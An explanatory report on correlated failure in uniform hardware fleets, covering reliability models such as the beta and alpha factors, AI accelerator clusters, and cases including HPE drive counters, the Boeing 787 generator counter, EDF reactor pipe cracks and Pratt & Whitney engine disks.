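# Correlated failure in a single supplier's hardware, and how redundancy trades against efficiency

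## What does it mean for machines to fail together?

Correlated failure means that machines break down together more often than they would by chance. It has long been a concern in nuclear plants and aviation, and more recently in the data centres that run artificial intelligence, because all of them use many identical machines to do one job. Operators normally keep spare machines to cover breakdowns, which works well when machines break one at a time but badly when they all break at once.

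Large data centres, the warehouses of computers behind online services, normally lose a few machines every day for unrelated reasons, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in one or a cable working loose in another. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Google's supercomputers of 4,096 TPUs, the company's own AI chips, an average of 0.08% of the machines fail each day. Software detects the broken machine, takes its group of 16 machines out of use and moves the work to a healthy spare group. Google kept the system available 99.98% of the time this way.

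The second data centre has just as many machines, but they are all the same model and run the same firmware, the low-level program built into a piece of hardware. One night the firmware misreads the date and every machine stops, including the spares. The technicians have nothing to swap in, because the shelf holds more of the same model. For years this data centre may have had fewer breakdowns than the first, and nobody could have predicted the outage from its daily failure rate. The example is invented, though real fleets have stopped in much this way.

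### Faults, triggers and failures

Standard computing vocabulary distinguishes a flaw from the breakdown it can cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a *fault* as the cause. A fault can lie dormant for years. If a tyre with a cut in its wall hits a pothole and blows out, the cut is the fault, the pothole is the trigger and the blowout is the failure.

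Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015) emphasize in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on nuclear plant control systems, that engineers cannot judge how dangerous a fault is until they know what would trigger it. The need for a trigger also explains how flaws get past good engineering, since testers find only the faults that their tests happen to trigger, and the rest ship with the product.

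A *fleet* is all the machines that an operator, or a whole sector, depends on for one kind of use, such as a city's buses. If the machines share one design and one supplier, they are a *uniform fleet*. Failures are *independent* when one does not change the probability of another, as with punctures from stray nails. If every bus has the same badly made fuel heater and all the heaters fail in the first hard frost, the city has a *common-mode fault*, meaning one flaw or event that disables many machines in the same way at about the same time.

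Machines can fail independently even if some of them are unreliable. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026), in *AIReSim*, a program for simulating breakdowns in AI clusters, drew on earlier findings that a small share of servers causes most of the repeated crashes. Weekly crashes are strong evidence that a server is faulty, but no evidence about its neighbour. Pattabiraman and colleagues call these repeated crashes "systematic failures", while the nuclear standards use "systematic fault" for a flaw in some or all components of a given type. An operator can deal with the first problem by removing the bad server from the cluster, but it cannot deal with the second by removing the whole type if it owns no other.

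Under a nuclear standard that Wood and colleagues cite, failures coincide when the interval between them is too short for repairs. A workshop can absorb a flaw that stops one bus a week for two years, but the same flaw stopping every bus in one week is a crisis. Whether components with the same hidden fault fail at scattered times or all together depends mostly on whether the trigger, such as a date, a frost or a software update, reaches them one by one or all at once.

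It also matters whether the machines share a location or a design. According to *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, an overview of the company's data centres, one failed electrical switchboard can take down 10,000 to 20,000 servers. These servers have only their location in common, so an operator can prepare by spreading each service over several switchboards. Spreading machines out does not protect against a flaw in the product. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes a manufacturing defect in a batch of hard drives, which can cause failures at the same time in every data centre that received drives from the batch. The remedies it lists are to stagger the replacement of drives and to mix batches or manufacturers within a data centre.

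### Common cause and common mode

Engineers have two terms for machines failing together and disagree on how the terms relate. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, uses "common cause" when a single cause brings down several items that would otherwise be independent, and "common mode" when different items fail in the same manner. A flood that shorts out a pump and jams a door is a common cause with two failure modes. *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*, a short note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, gives an example that fits both terms, in which two pressure detectors fail because a mechanic calibrated them incorrectly.

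Other bodies define these terms differently. According to Wood and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats common-mode failure as a subset of common-cause failure, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) long used "common mode" for the whole class and has since switched to "common cause". A *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety* criticized the lack of a standard definition of common-cause failure, and a review in the same journal, *Common-mode/common cause failure*, joined the two terms with a slash in its title.

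The distinction between a shared cause and a shared way of failing is useful in accident investigations. It mostly disappears in a uniform fleet, because identical machines exposed to the same cause tend to fail in the same way. The rest of this report therefore uses "common-mode fault" for both, and "correlated failure" for the resulting pattern.

Failures can also be correlated without a shared flaw, as in a domino effect. When one power line trips, its load shifts to the next line, which overheats and trips as well. The NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry in the regulator's list of safety concerns, first covered identical components in identical or nearly identical conditions, and the NRC later widened it to include domino effects.

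### Spares, reserves and differences

*Redundancy* means having more machines than the job needs, so that some can fail. A car's spare wheel is an example. *Reserve capacity* is the capacity held above expected demand, usually expressed as a percentage of that demand. A bus company that needs 100 buses at rush hour and owns 110 has a reserve of 10%.

Reserve servers cost money even when nothing breaks. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe a job that needs 4,096 servers and receives 16 more as "warm standbys", which stay switched on and take over when a server fails. The standbys draw power and can do no other work while they wait. A second, cheaper pool of servers runs other jobs until the operator needs it, but takes longer to step in. The 16 standbys can cover far more than 16 failures over the life of the job, because repaired servers return before the standbys run out. Both kinds of reserve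 depend on servers failing only one or two at a time.

*Diversity* means meeting one need with machines of different designs or from different suppliers. Two electric heaters give a household redundancy, but both stop in a power cut. Replacing one with a wood stove adds diversity, because the stove works without electricity. Primatech gives the industrial example of a pressure vessel with two relief valves. The second valve protects the vessel if the first sticks, but residue that plugs one can plug both. A safer design pairs a valve with a burst disc, a thin plate that ruptures when the pressure gets too high.

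The number of suppliers is not a reliable measure of diversity. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of the NRC's guidance, a difference in manufacturer's name is generally not enough by itself. The NRC even ranks two fundamentally different designs from the same manufacturer above one design built by two manufacturers. If both of the city's bus makers buy their fuel heaters from the same workshop, having a second maker does not help when the heaters fail in the frost.

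### Accelerators, and why one broken chip stops thousands

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers, which it does far faster than a general-purpose processor. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are accelerators. A large AI model needs far more of this arithmetic than one chip can do in a useful amount of time, so operators wire thousands of chips together and split the work.

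The number of chips used together for training has climbed quickly. In 2022, according to Meta (2025), the company had to scale its training jobs from 128 GPUs to 4,000 within a few weeks, and it later emptied five data centres to build a single cluster of 129,000. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the networks inside such clusters, describes training runs that occupy more than 10,000 accelerators for weeks or months.

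The chips in a training job wait for each other's results, so one broken part can halt the whole job, which then restarts from its last saved copy. *MCCL* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure in under half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Much smaller clusters also have failures, though less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs.

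Nearly all the chips in a halted cluster are healthy, so the cluster has not failed together even though they all sit idle. They resume work once the operator replaces the broken part. After a common-mode fault, there may be no healthy chips on which to restart.

The industry has made real progress in reducing halted jobs, but we can infer little from it about common-mode faults. Meta and its partners cut the rate of interruptions about fiftyfold. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring problems such as memory errors. It also describes keeping machines with a record of failure out of large training runs. These are good results against scattered failures, but excluding bad machines works only if the others are sound, and a common-mode fault can affect all of them.

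Ordinary web services tolerate machine failures better than training does, because Meta can retry a failed request on another machine, as long as one is working.

### What uniformity saves, and what it carries

Operators still run uniform fleets because they are efficient: fewer machines stand idle, technicians need only one set of parts and skills, larger orders lower the price per machine, and engineers maintain one version of the software.

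Meta offers a single type of server, with one processor and a fixed amount of memory, for all its computing outside AI. Every product draws on the same pool, so a server that one product no longer needs can go to another. Meta has also standardized software, moving its products from three different systems for a common kind of database to one.

Meta's AI hardware shows the drawbacks of a mixed fleet. The company deploys five or six different types a year, and complains that the mixture makes work hard to move between machines, which leaves some underused, and that engineers resist new hardware that forces them to rewrite their programs. Google has a similar problem. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues report in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2026) that every new generation of accelerator needs its own tuning, and that a change which speeds up one workload may slow down another. They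 also point out that some idleness is deliberate, because a fleet with no spare machines has nowhere to put an urgent job. Even a fleet run for efficiency should therefore keep some machines idle.

Whatever makes a fleet cheap to run also lets a flaw reach all of it. Meta can push a change of settings to millions of running programs within seconds, and it releases a new version of the code on more than half a million servers every three hours. A bad change could spread just as fast. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* acknowledges that frequent updates raise the risk of outages. To manage that risk, the company uses automated testing, health checks and staged rollouts, in which a few machines receive the change before the rest.

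Staged rollouts work well against flaws that appear quickly, but they offer little protection against firmware that misreads a date, because every machine passes its checks and then they all reach that date together. Hardware flaws are harder still to fix. An operator can withdraw a bad update, but a flaw in a chip's design stays in every copy until someone finds a workaround or replaces the chips.

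The failures described so far affect only one operator's fleet. *Systemic risk* is the risk that one failure disables a whole sector, or several at once, rather than only the firm where it began. If only one city's buses have the bad fuel heaters, its residents walk to work for a week, and the city perhaps borrows buses from a neighbor. But if every city in the country bought the same bus, because it was the cheapest and the mechanics already knew it, then hospitals and schools everywhere are short of staff on the same morning, and no city has a bus to lend.

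## Why do identical spares stop helping?

An operator cannot know which machines will break tomorrow, but with decent records it can estimate how many will, and so how many spares it needs. The estimate gets better as the fleet grows because independent failures average out. Correlation between failures prevents this averaging, even when it is too weak for any technician to notice.

### Ten thousand machines

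Suppose a fleet has 10,000 machines and each is down 1% of the time, so 100 are down on an average day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count, roughly its typical distance from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 10. Nearly every day has between 70 and 130 machines down, and more than 140 are down on fewer than one day in 10,000. A reserve of about 1.4% is therefore plenty.

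Now suppose that a single shared cause stops either every machine or none. Each machine is still down 1% of the time, so its log would look the same in both fleets. The average number down is also still 100, but now all 10,000 machines fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days. The standard deviation is 10,000 times the square root of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 995. The 140 spares are no help, because they aren't needed on most days and fail with the other machines on the day they are.

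### A correlation of one in a hundred

The correlation r between two machines' failures is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. Real fleets fall in between. If each machine is down with probability p, both are down with probability p² + r·p(1 − p). For p = 1% and r = 0.01, that is 0.0199%, against 0.01% under independence. So when one machine is down, any particular other machine has about a 2% chance of being down too, instead of 1%.

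To get from pairs to the whole fleet, write 1 for a machine that is down and 0 for one that works. The failed fraction F is the sum of these numbers over all n machines, divided by n. The variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) contains n terms of size p(1 − p), one for each machine, and n(n − 1) terms of size r·p(1 − p), one for each machine paired with each other machine. Dividing by n² gives:

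Var(F) = p(1 − p) [ r + (1 − r)/n ]

With r = 0 and 10,000 machines, the bracket is 0.0001. With r = 0.01 it is 0.0101, about a hundred times as large, so the standard deviation rises tenfold, from about 10 machines to about 100. Buying more machines shrinks the term (1 − r)/n towards zero but doesn't change r. The table shows the standard deviation of the failed fraction, as a share of the fleet, when each machine is down 1% of the time.

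| Machines in the fleet | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The bracket equals one divided by the number of independent machines that would fluctuate just as much. At r = 0.01, a fleet of 10,000 is as steady as 99 independent machines, and no fleet, however large, is steadier than 100 of them. Large operators expect to need proportionally fewer spares than small ones, but near this limit, growing further barely reduces the proportion.

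Even the correlation r doesn't show an operator what the bad days look like. Suppose one fleet has no machines down on cool days and about 200 down on hot days, with the two kinds of day equally common. Suppose another has ordinary scattered failures all year and also loses every machine at once for 53 minutes. Both have a correlation of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 100 machines. In the first fleet, 250 spares would almost always be enough. In the second, no number of identical spares would help during those 53 minutes.

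### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers ran into this problem early, because a reactor's safety depends on duplicate pumps and generators that stand idle until an emergency. Multiplying their small failure probabilities together greatly underestimates the chance that they all fail. The standard correction goes back to Fleming (1974), *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. It attributes a share of each unit's failures, called beta, to causes that also affect its duplicates, and the rest to causes that affect that unit alone. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group.

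If a pump fails to start 1% of the time and beta is 10%, shared causes account for 0.1 percentage points of that and the pump's own faults for 0.9. A pair fails if a shared cause occurs (0.1%) or if both pumps fail separately (0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%), for a total of about 0.108%. That is nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. A third identical pump makes separate failure of every pump very unlikely but leaves the 0.1% from shared causes unchanged, so the total is 0.1001%. The buyer pays 50% more for pumps and reduces the chance of failure by about 7%.

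Adding identical pumps cannot bring the failure probability below 0.1%, which is beta times p, so lowering it further takes a lower beta or a better pump. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) draws the same conclusion for spacecraft and other systems that need high reliability. Jones puts the common-mode share at about a tenth of all failures and finds that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

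Whether it helps to keep spares switched off depends on the cause of failure. *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (Jones, 2016) distinguishes single outside events from flaws in the product. Stored spares survive a power surge that burns out every running unit, but they contain the same design defects as the units they replace. Such a defect can make units fail at different times, so that each replacement fails in turn.

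For a pair, beta and r are almost equal. A beta of 10% at p = 1% gives r = 0.099. If the model's all-or-nothing assumption held for 10,000 machines, around 90 would be down almost every day and all 10,000 would be down on one day in a thousand. The standard deviation would be about 313 machines, but no day's count would differ from the mean by roughly that much.

Even a tiny beta matters when redundancy is high. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a course text on aircraft safety, describes an airliner with three generator channels, each of which failed on about 9.5 flights in 10,000. Cubing that rate predicts less than one total loss in a billion flights, but in service total losses were several hundred times more frequent. A beta of 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000, would be enough to produce that difference. The text attributes most of the difference to causes that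 the channels share, and part of it to dormant faults, which go unnoticed until a maintenance check.

Identical units also age together. In the same text, a component has a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 per flight hour when the aircraft is new and 5 in 10,000 after 10,000 hours. Each unit is then 2.5 times as likely to fail, but the chance of losing both on the same one-hour flight is 6.25 times as high. This can happen without any flaw or triggering event if the units entered service at the same time.

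### Shocks that reach some machines and not others

The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more general model in 1967, in which machines fail when random shocks hit them. With two machines, some shocks stop only the first, some stop only the second, and some stop both. Suppose each machine gets 0.9 shocks of its own a year on average, and shared shocks occur 0.1 times a year. Each machine then fails once a year on average, and a tenth of its failures are shared, so beta is 10%. But only 0.1 of the 1.9 breakdown events a year, about 5%, stop both machines, so the shared fraction depends on whether the analyst counts machine failures or breakdown events.

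The full model needs one clock for each possible group of machines, so three machines need seven clocks and ten need 1,023. With 10,000 machines, the number of clocks has more than 3,000 digits. Nobody can estimate that many rates, so every practical method drops most of the clocks. The beta-factor model keeps one clock for each machine and one shared by all of them.

W. E. Vesely proposed a compromise, the binomial failure rate model, which is the subject of *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*. Shocks arrive at a constant rate, and each machine independently fails with a fixed probability when one does. If that probability is one half, a shock disables both machines of a pair a quarter of the time, but all ten machines of a group only about once in a thousand shocks. About half of a 10,000-machine fleet would survive each shock. Spares keep helping in this model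 because each one may survive a shock that disables the others.

Whether identical spares stop helping in practice depends on how many shocks are what engineers call "lethal", meaning that no machine survives them. Some machines usually survive surges and heatwaves because they differ in wear and position, but a firmware bug in date handling is lethal to every machine that runs it.

### What engineers have measured

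*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), the largest field study outside the nuclear industry, found more shared failures than engineers had assumed. The researchers reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. From these records, they proposed betas of 11% for pressure safety valves, 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas and fire detectors, and 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. The older values rested mostly on expert judgement and nuclear data, so earlier predictions for redundant safety equipment in this industry were probably too optimistic.

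IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, also uses the beta-factor model and gives engineers a checklist for choosing beta. Hauge and colleagues wrote their own checklists for each type of equipment because installations differed widely. For a given type, some installations had no common-mode events and others had a great many.

American reactors have the longest record. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the figures that the NRC uses, which come from a database at Idaho National Laboratory. For a typical pair of components, about 2% of failure events disable both. For pumps that fail to start, the figure is 1.1%. The highest is 15%, for the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, when extreme conditions outside clog them. That makes sense, because a plant's screens all stand in the same river or sea.

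The chance that a failure is shared varies as much by cause as by type of equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared failures by origin in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. Failures caused by the environment were two to three times as likely to be shared as the general average, and those caused by errors in design, manufacture or installation were 40% to 80% more likely. Faults internal to one component, such as wear, were about half as likely to be shared as the average. An average that includes worn bearings can therefore understate the risk of shared failure from a flaw in a chip's design.

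The reactor records also show that the beta-factor model is too gloomy about third and fourth units. According to a handbook of the NRC, risk analysts at US plants have mostly replaced it with models that allow for partial losses, though it remains useful where data are scarce. The NRC itself uses the alpha-factor model, in which alpha-2 is the share of failure events that take out exactly two units of a group, alpha-3 the share that take out exactly three, and so on. The chance of losing all three units of a group is then:

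(α₁p)³ + (3/2)(α₁p)(α₂p) + α₃p

The first term covers three separate failures, the middle term covers one unit failing alone while a shared cause disables the other two, and the last covers a single cause disabling all three. In a typical group of three, alpha-2 is about 1.4% and alpha-3 about 0.5%. The table applies these averages, and the matching ones for groups of two and four, to units that each fail 1% of the time.

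| Identical units | Chance of losing all, independent | With a beta of 10% | With US reactor averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.030% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.0050% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% | 0.0026% |

The third reactor unit cuts the risk sixfold and the fourth roughly halves it, whereas each would cut it a hundredfold if failures were independent. Identical spare pumps and valves therefore lose their value gradually, but the beta column is probably more accurate for machines that run the same software and meet the same trigger at the same moment.

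### How little the data can show

All of these numbers rest on few events. A fleet of 10,000 machines that runs for a year yields 10,000 machine-years of data on isolated failures, but only one fleet-year of data on faults that hit every machine. Suppose an operator has gone five years without a fleet-wide outage. If such outages strike at random at a steady rate, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. Ruling out a rate of one every 20 years with the same confidence would take 60 years without an outage, and no hardware design stays in use that long.

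The reactor industry is running short of common-mode events to study, even though it pools the experience of all its plants. Ma and colleagues count 164 such events at US plants from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, in which every unit of the group was lost, fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good for the plants but makes common-mode failures harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues think the field may need a new method.

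Analysts have also dropped bad years from the data. According to *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021), the 2003 update left out the years before 1985, the 2005 update those before 1991, and the 2009 update those before 1997, each time because the earlier years contained far more events. The 2020 update starts in 2006. The generic chance that a failure disables both units of a pair fell from 4% to 2% as analysts replaced data from 1991–2005 with data from 1997–2015.

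This is defensible because plants fixed many of the old faults, and a current estimate should not include faults that no longer exist. But if part of the decline was luck, the newer figures are too low, and nobody will find out until the next cluster of failures. An operator who judges a supplier by its last few trouble-free years runs the same risk with far less data.

When events are this scarce, small decisions by the analyst can matter more than the evidence. Ma and Kvarfordt corrected an estimate for certain steam-driven emergency pumps, because it had wrongly included plants that own only one such pump and so cannot lose a pair. The five remaining plants had no common-mode events in 15 years and almost no failures of any kind. The correction alone raised the estimated chance that a failure would disable both pumps from 0.6% to 2%. The new figure is the generic starting value, because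 there were too few data to change it.

The choice of estimator can make the estimated risk of common-mode failure too high or too low. Kelly and Hemphill tested several estimators on simulated data that imitated sparse records from different plants. Beta-factor estimates erred on the high side. Estimates from the binomial failure rate model did best when common-mode failures were extremely rare, but could be too low when failures did not follow the binomial pattern the model assumes. The NRC has also warned that uncertainties in its own modelling can exaggerate the danger.

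Estimates from small groups of pumps are also hard to apply to a hall full of accelerators. The American tables stop at groups of eight. When a plant's records come from smaller groups, analysts scale them up with an assumed factor, which they lowered from 0.85 to 0.50 in 2003 after judging the old value much too cautious. No comparable table exists for 10,000 identical chips, and a beta taken from pumps would be little better than a guess. Records of flaws that have already stopped, or nearly stopped, whole product lines elsewhere are more useful evidence for such a fleet.

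## Which faults have hit a whole fleet at once?

Fleet-wide faults are too rare for good statistics, but a few are documented in detail from discovery to final repair. They differ mainly in what triggers them. Some appear when an internal counter reaches a certain value, and every machine with the same count then stops within hours. Damage from a flawed design or a bad batch of material builds up over years. Inspectors can catch it before anything breaks, though they may have to take a quarter of the fleet out of service to inspect it.

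### Counters that run out

In November 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a maker of servers and storage, warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of use (three years, 270 days and eight hours). StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019) reproduces the bulletin, which describes a firmware defect that HPE had learned about from the drives' manufacturer. Once a drive had failed, nobody could recover the drive or its data.

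The number of hours is a clue to the cause. A 16-bit counter that uses one bit for the sign can go no higher than 32,767. One more hour turns the count into a large negative number, and a program not written to handle a negative age may stop working. The Register's *Gospel according to HPE* (2019) gave a counter of this kind as the suspected cause. HPE called the problem a firmware defect without going into detail.

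Operators protect stored data by grouping drives into an array, which holds enough extra information to rebuild the contents of one or two lost drives. Suppose an array has eight drives and survives the loss of any two, each drive has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and rebuilding a lost drive takes a day. If failures are independent, the chance that two more drives fail during a rebuild is about one in 60 million. But if all eight drives have the faulty firmware and went into service on the same afternoon, as drives in a new server usually do, they all fail at about the same hour and the data is lost. HPE warned of this, and *HPE Advisory*, from the Irish government's cyber security agency (NCSC Ireland), repeated the warning.

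An identical spare helps only if it has been kept powered off, because the counter runs only while a drive has power. A drive in a drawer still has its full 32,768 hours left, but a "hot spare", which sits powered on in the array so that it can take over at once, fails along with the others. Neither kind brings the data back. That takes a backup, and a backup on the same model of drive, installed in the same week, would be lost in the same week. Starting the drives a few days apart would have saved the array, because each rebuild would have finished before the next drive failed.

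The counter measures use rather than the date, so failures across the industry would have been spread over time, though each affected owner would have lost everything at once. An array started at the beginning of March 2016 would have reached its limit in late November 2019, a week after HPE's bulletin, and one started a year later would have had another year to run.

HPE supplied new firmware to fix the fault, but customers had to spend staff time installing it or lose data. HPE said that anyone who ignored the notice "accepts the risk of incurring future related errors".

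In February 2020, a supplier told HPE about another flaw, which destroyed drives at 40,000 hours, or a little over four and a half years. HPE calculated from shipping dates that almost none of its affected drives could reach that age before October, which left customers eight months to update. Other companies had bought the same drives, so a firm that had split its servers between HPE and a rival could have had the flaw in both halves. HPE later reported a third flaw, at 70,000 hours, in a notice that the defect database BugZero has copied. HPE describes it as unrelated to the other two and, again, not unique to its own products. Three separate flaws of this kind in one company's drives suggest that they are not isolated accidents.

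Ordinary testing misses such flaws because no manufacturer runs a drive for four years before selling it. Testers can find them by setting the counter forward, but only if they think to do so.

Boeing did find such a fault in the laboratory. Its 787 airliner has generator control units, which are computers that regulate the electricity from the generators. Each contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode and stops supplying power. Four of these units control the engine generators. If all four had started up together, they would shut down together, and the aircraft would lose its alternating current in any phase of flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered that this could cause loss of control. A counter that ticks a hundred times a second reaches 2³¹ in about 248 days, so the cause was probably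 the same kind of limit as in the drives, with 32 binary digits instead of 16.

The FAA's order appeared in the Federal Register (2015) on 1 May and took effect that day. The agency skipped the usual public comment because it thought the danger too urgent. The order required airlines to switch the power fully off and on again at least every 120 days. An aircraft that missed one restart would still get the next at 240 days, just in time to prevent the fault. Each restart took one hour of labour, which the FAA priced at $85, or $2,380 for all 28 of the 787s then on the US register.

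The permanent fix took longer. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the FAA's replacement order, gave operators until November 2019 to install new software in all six control units on each aircraft. When the order was issued, 55 American aircraft were affected. Boeing supplied the software free, but its warranty didn't cover the work, so the airlines paid for the labour. The FAA's estimates come to less than $100,000 for the whole American fleet, including two other updates that some of the aircraft needed.

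The Boeing flaw could have cut the power to an airliner in flight, but removing it cost each airline less than a small car because Boeing found it before any aircraft had been left powered on for 248 days. The drives could not be fixed as easily, because restarting them did not reset their count. A faulty software update leaves less time to act than either of these flaws, because the supplier delivers the flaw and its trigger together, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

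### Cracks in France's newest reactors

In 2021 the state-controlled utility EDF ran all 56 of France's nuclear power reactors. Late that year, during the ten-year inspection of Civaux 1, its inspectors found defects near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which sends water into the reactor's cooling circuit in an emergency. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, a yearly report for investors, reports that the company then found similar defects in the three other reactors of the same series, Civaux 2, Chooz 1 and Chooz 2, and in Penly 1, which belongs to a different series.

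The defects were cracks from stress corrosion, which occurs when metal is under tension in surroundings that slowly attack it. ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority, explained that engineers knew the phenomenon from other parts of the reactors but had not expected it in these pipes, because stainless steel was supposed to resist it. The cracks start on the pipe's inner wall and are hard to detect. They weaken the pipe, so it could break under a severe load.

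EDF shut down all four reactors of the first series, called N4, and brought forward the shutdowns of several others to inspect them. It also developed an ultrasonic method to measure how deep the cracks went. By the summer of 2022 its engineers had concluded that the main factors were the layout of the pipes and the stresses on them from heat and mechanical loads. On that basis EDF judged 16 of the 56 reactors, or 29%, most susceptible: the four N4 reactors and the twelve of a series called P'4.

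These 16 were the newest reactors in the fleet, so age alone cannot explain the cracks. The older reactors came from the same national industry and had the same owner, but most of the fleet escaped the worst of the problem because its pipes had different designs. That fits the American regulator's view that differences in design matter more than differences in manufacturer. If France had built 56 copies of its latest reactor, EDF might have had to treat them all.

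Repairs ran through 2022 and 2023. When EDF wrote its report for 2022, it had treated or was working on ten of the 16 reactors, and it planned to finish the rest by the end of 2023. For the P'4 reactors, it decided to replace all the pipes in the two circuits concerned without first checking each for cracks, because a standard job is easier to schedule.

EDF's reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2022, 81.7 TWh (23%) less than the year before. The company cut its forecast four times between January and November.

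Corrosion did not cause the entire drop, though accounts of the episode often say it did. EDF was already in the middle of a long programme of overhauls, and the pandemic had pushed maintenance from 2020 into later years. The company had allowed for both in its earlier forecast of 330 to 360 TWh for 2022, which it made before it knew of any cracks. The middle of that range is about 16 TWh below the output of 2021, so overhauls and postponed maintenance probably account for about a fifth of the drop. The remaining 66 TWh was unexpected. Corrosion must explain most of that, but overhauls that ran late and strikes in the autumn added to it. An exact split is impossible because EDF used some planned shutdowns to inspect the pipes.

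Imports and gas-fired power stations filled much of the gap. France, usually a large exporter of electricity, imported more than it exported in 2022 for the first time in over forty years. The shortfall came when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven European gas and power prices to record levels. EDF, which had to buy power that its own reactors would normally have produced, reported a loss of €17.9 billion for the year. The loss was not due to the cracks alone, because the French government also made EDF sell extra power cheaply to its competitors.

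### Contaminated metal in jet engines

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan is a jet engine with a gearbox that lets the front fan turn more slowly than the turbine behind it, which saves fuel. It powers many Airbus A320neo aircraft, all Airbus A220s and the newer Embraer regional jets. Heavy metal disks inside the engine hold the blades and spin at very high speed. Pratt & Whitney makes these disks by compressing nickel-alloy powder, some of which contained impurities. An impurity can start a crack, and a cracked disk can burst and throw fragments through the engine's casing.

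The first clue to the geared turbofan's fault came from an older engine, the V2500. In March 2020 a V2500 turbine disk burst as an Airbus was taking off in Vietnam, and investigators traced the failure to the disk's metal. The first inspection order for the geared turbofan took effect in November 2022. On 4 August 2023 Pratt & Whitney told airlines to remove a first group of suspect engines by 15 September.

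The groundings then grew for another year and a half. They peaked in March 2025, when 648 of the 2,344 aircraft with these engines (28%) were in long-term storage, according to *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026), a study that IATA, the airlines' trade association, prepared with the consultancy Emerton. By July 2025 the number had fallen to 560 (23%).

Other counts of grounded aircraft differ because they cover different things. Smits (2026), in *United CEO*, reported that Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, spoke in June 2026 of about 900 grounded aircraft. That figure covers shortages of engines and parts of every make. RTX (2026), the parent company of Pratt & Whitney, reports only on the version of the engine that powers the A320neo family, and gives the change in groundings but not the total.

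Even IATA's count is too high as a measure of the powder problem, because it includes every aircraft with these engines that was in storage for any technical reason. The engines' other problems included oil leaks, vibration, corroded hubs and cracked blades. Without counting the powder inspections, a geared turbofan needed the workshop after 5,000 to 6,000 flights, while a mature engine on this kind of aircraft typically lasts 15,000 to 20,000. Nobody can cleanly separate the aircraft waiting because of the powder from those waiting because of a worn combustor, since they were in the same queue.

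Airlines filled the gap mostly with older aircraft. IndiGo, an Indian airline and one of the largest buyers of the A320neo, kept 14 older A320s that it had planned to retire, extended the leases on 36 more and leased another 11. Its fuel bill rose, because the new engines were meant to use less fuel than the old ones. Wizz Air, a Hungarian low-cost airline, cut its capacity by at least 10% in 2023. Air New Zealand at one point had as much as 20% of its fleet out of service and leased extra aircraft and engines to keep to its timetable, according to Reuters' *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026).

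The supplier and its customers shared the cost. RTX paid customers roughly $170 million over the powder in the first quarter of 2026 and $150 million in the second. Air New Zealand's chief executive told Reuters that such compensation covered only part of the airline's extra costs, and that it would take 12 to 18 months to get rid of the additional leases. Fox put airlines' extra spending on leased engines at $2.6 billion in 2025 in *Solving the supply chain issue*, a presentation for IATA, though that figure includes every make of engine. Reuters also found that six large American airline operations spent about 68% more on engine maintenance in 2025 than in 2019 while flying only 10% more hours. The official data behind that comparison do not give a cause, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to Pratt & Whitney.

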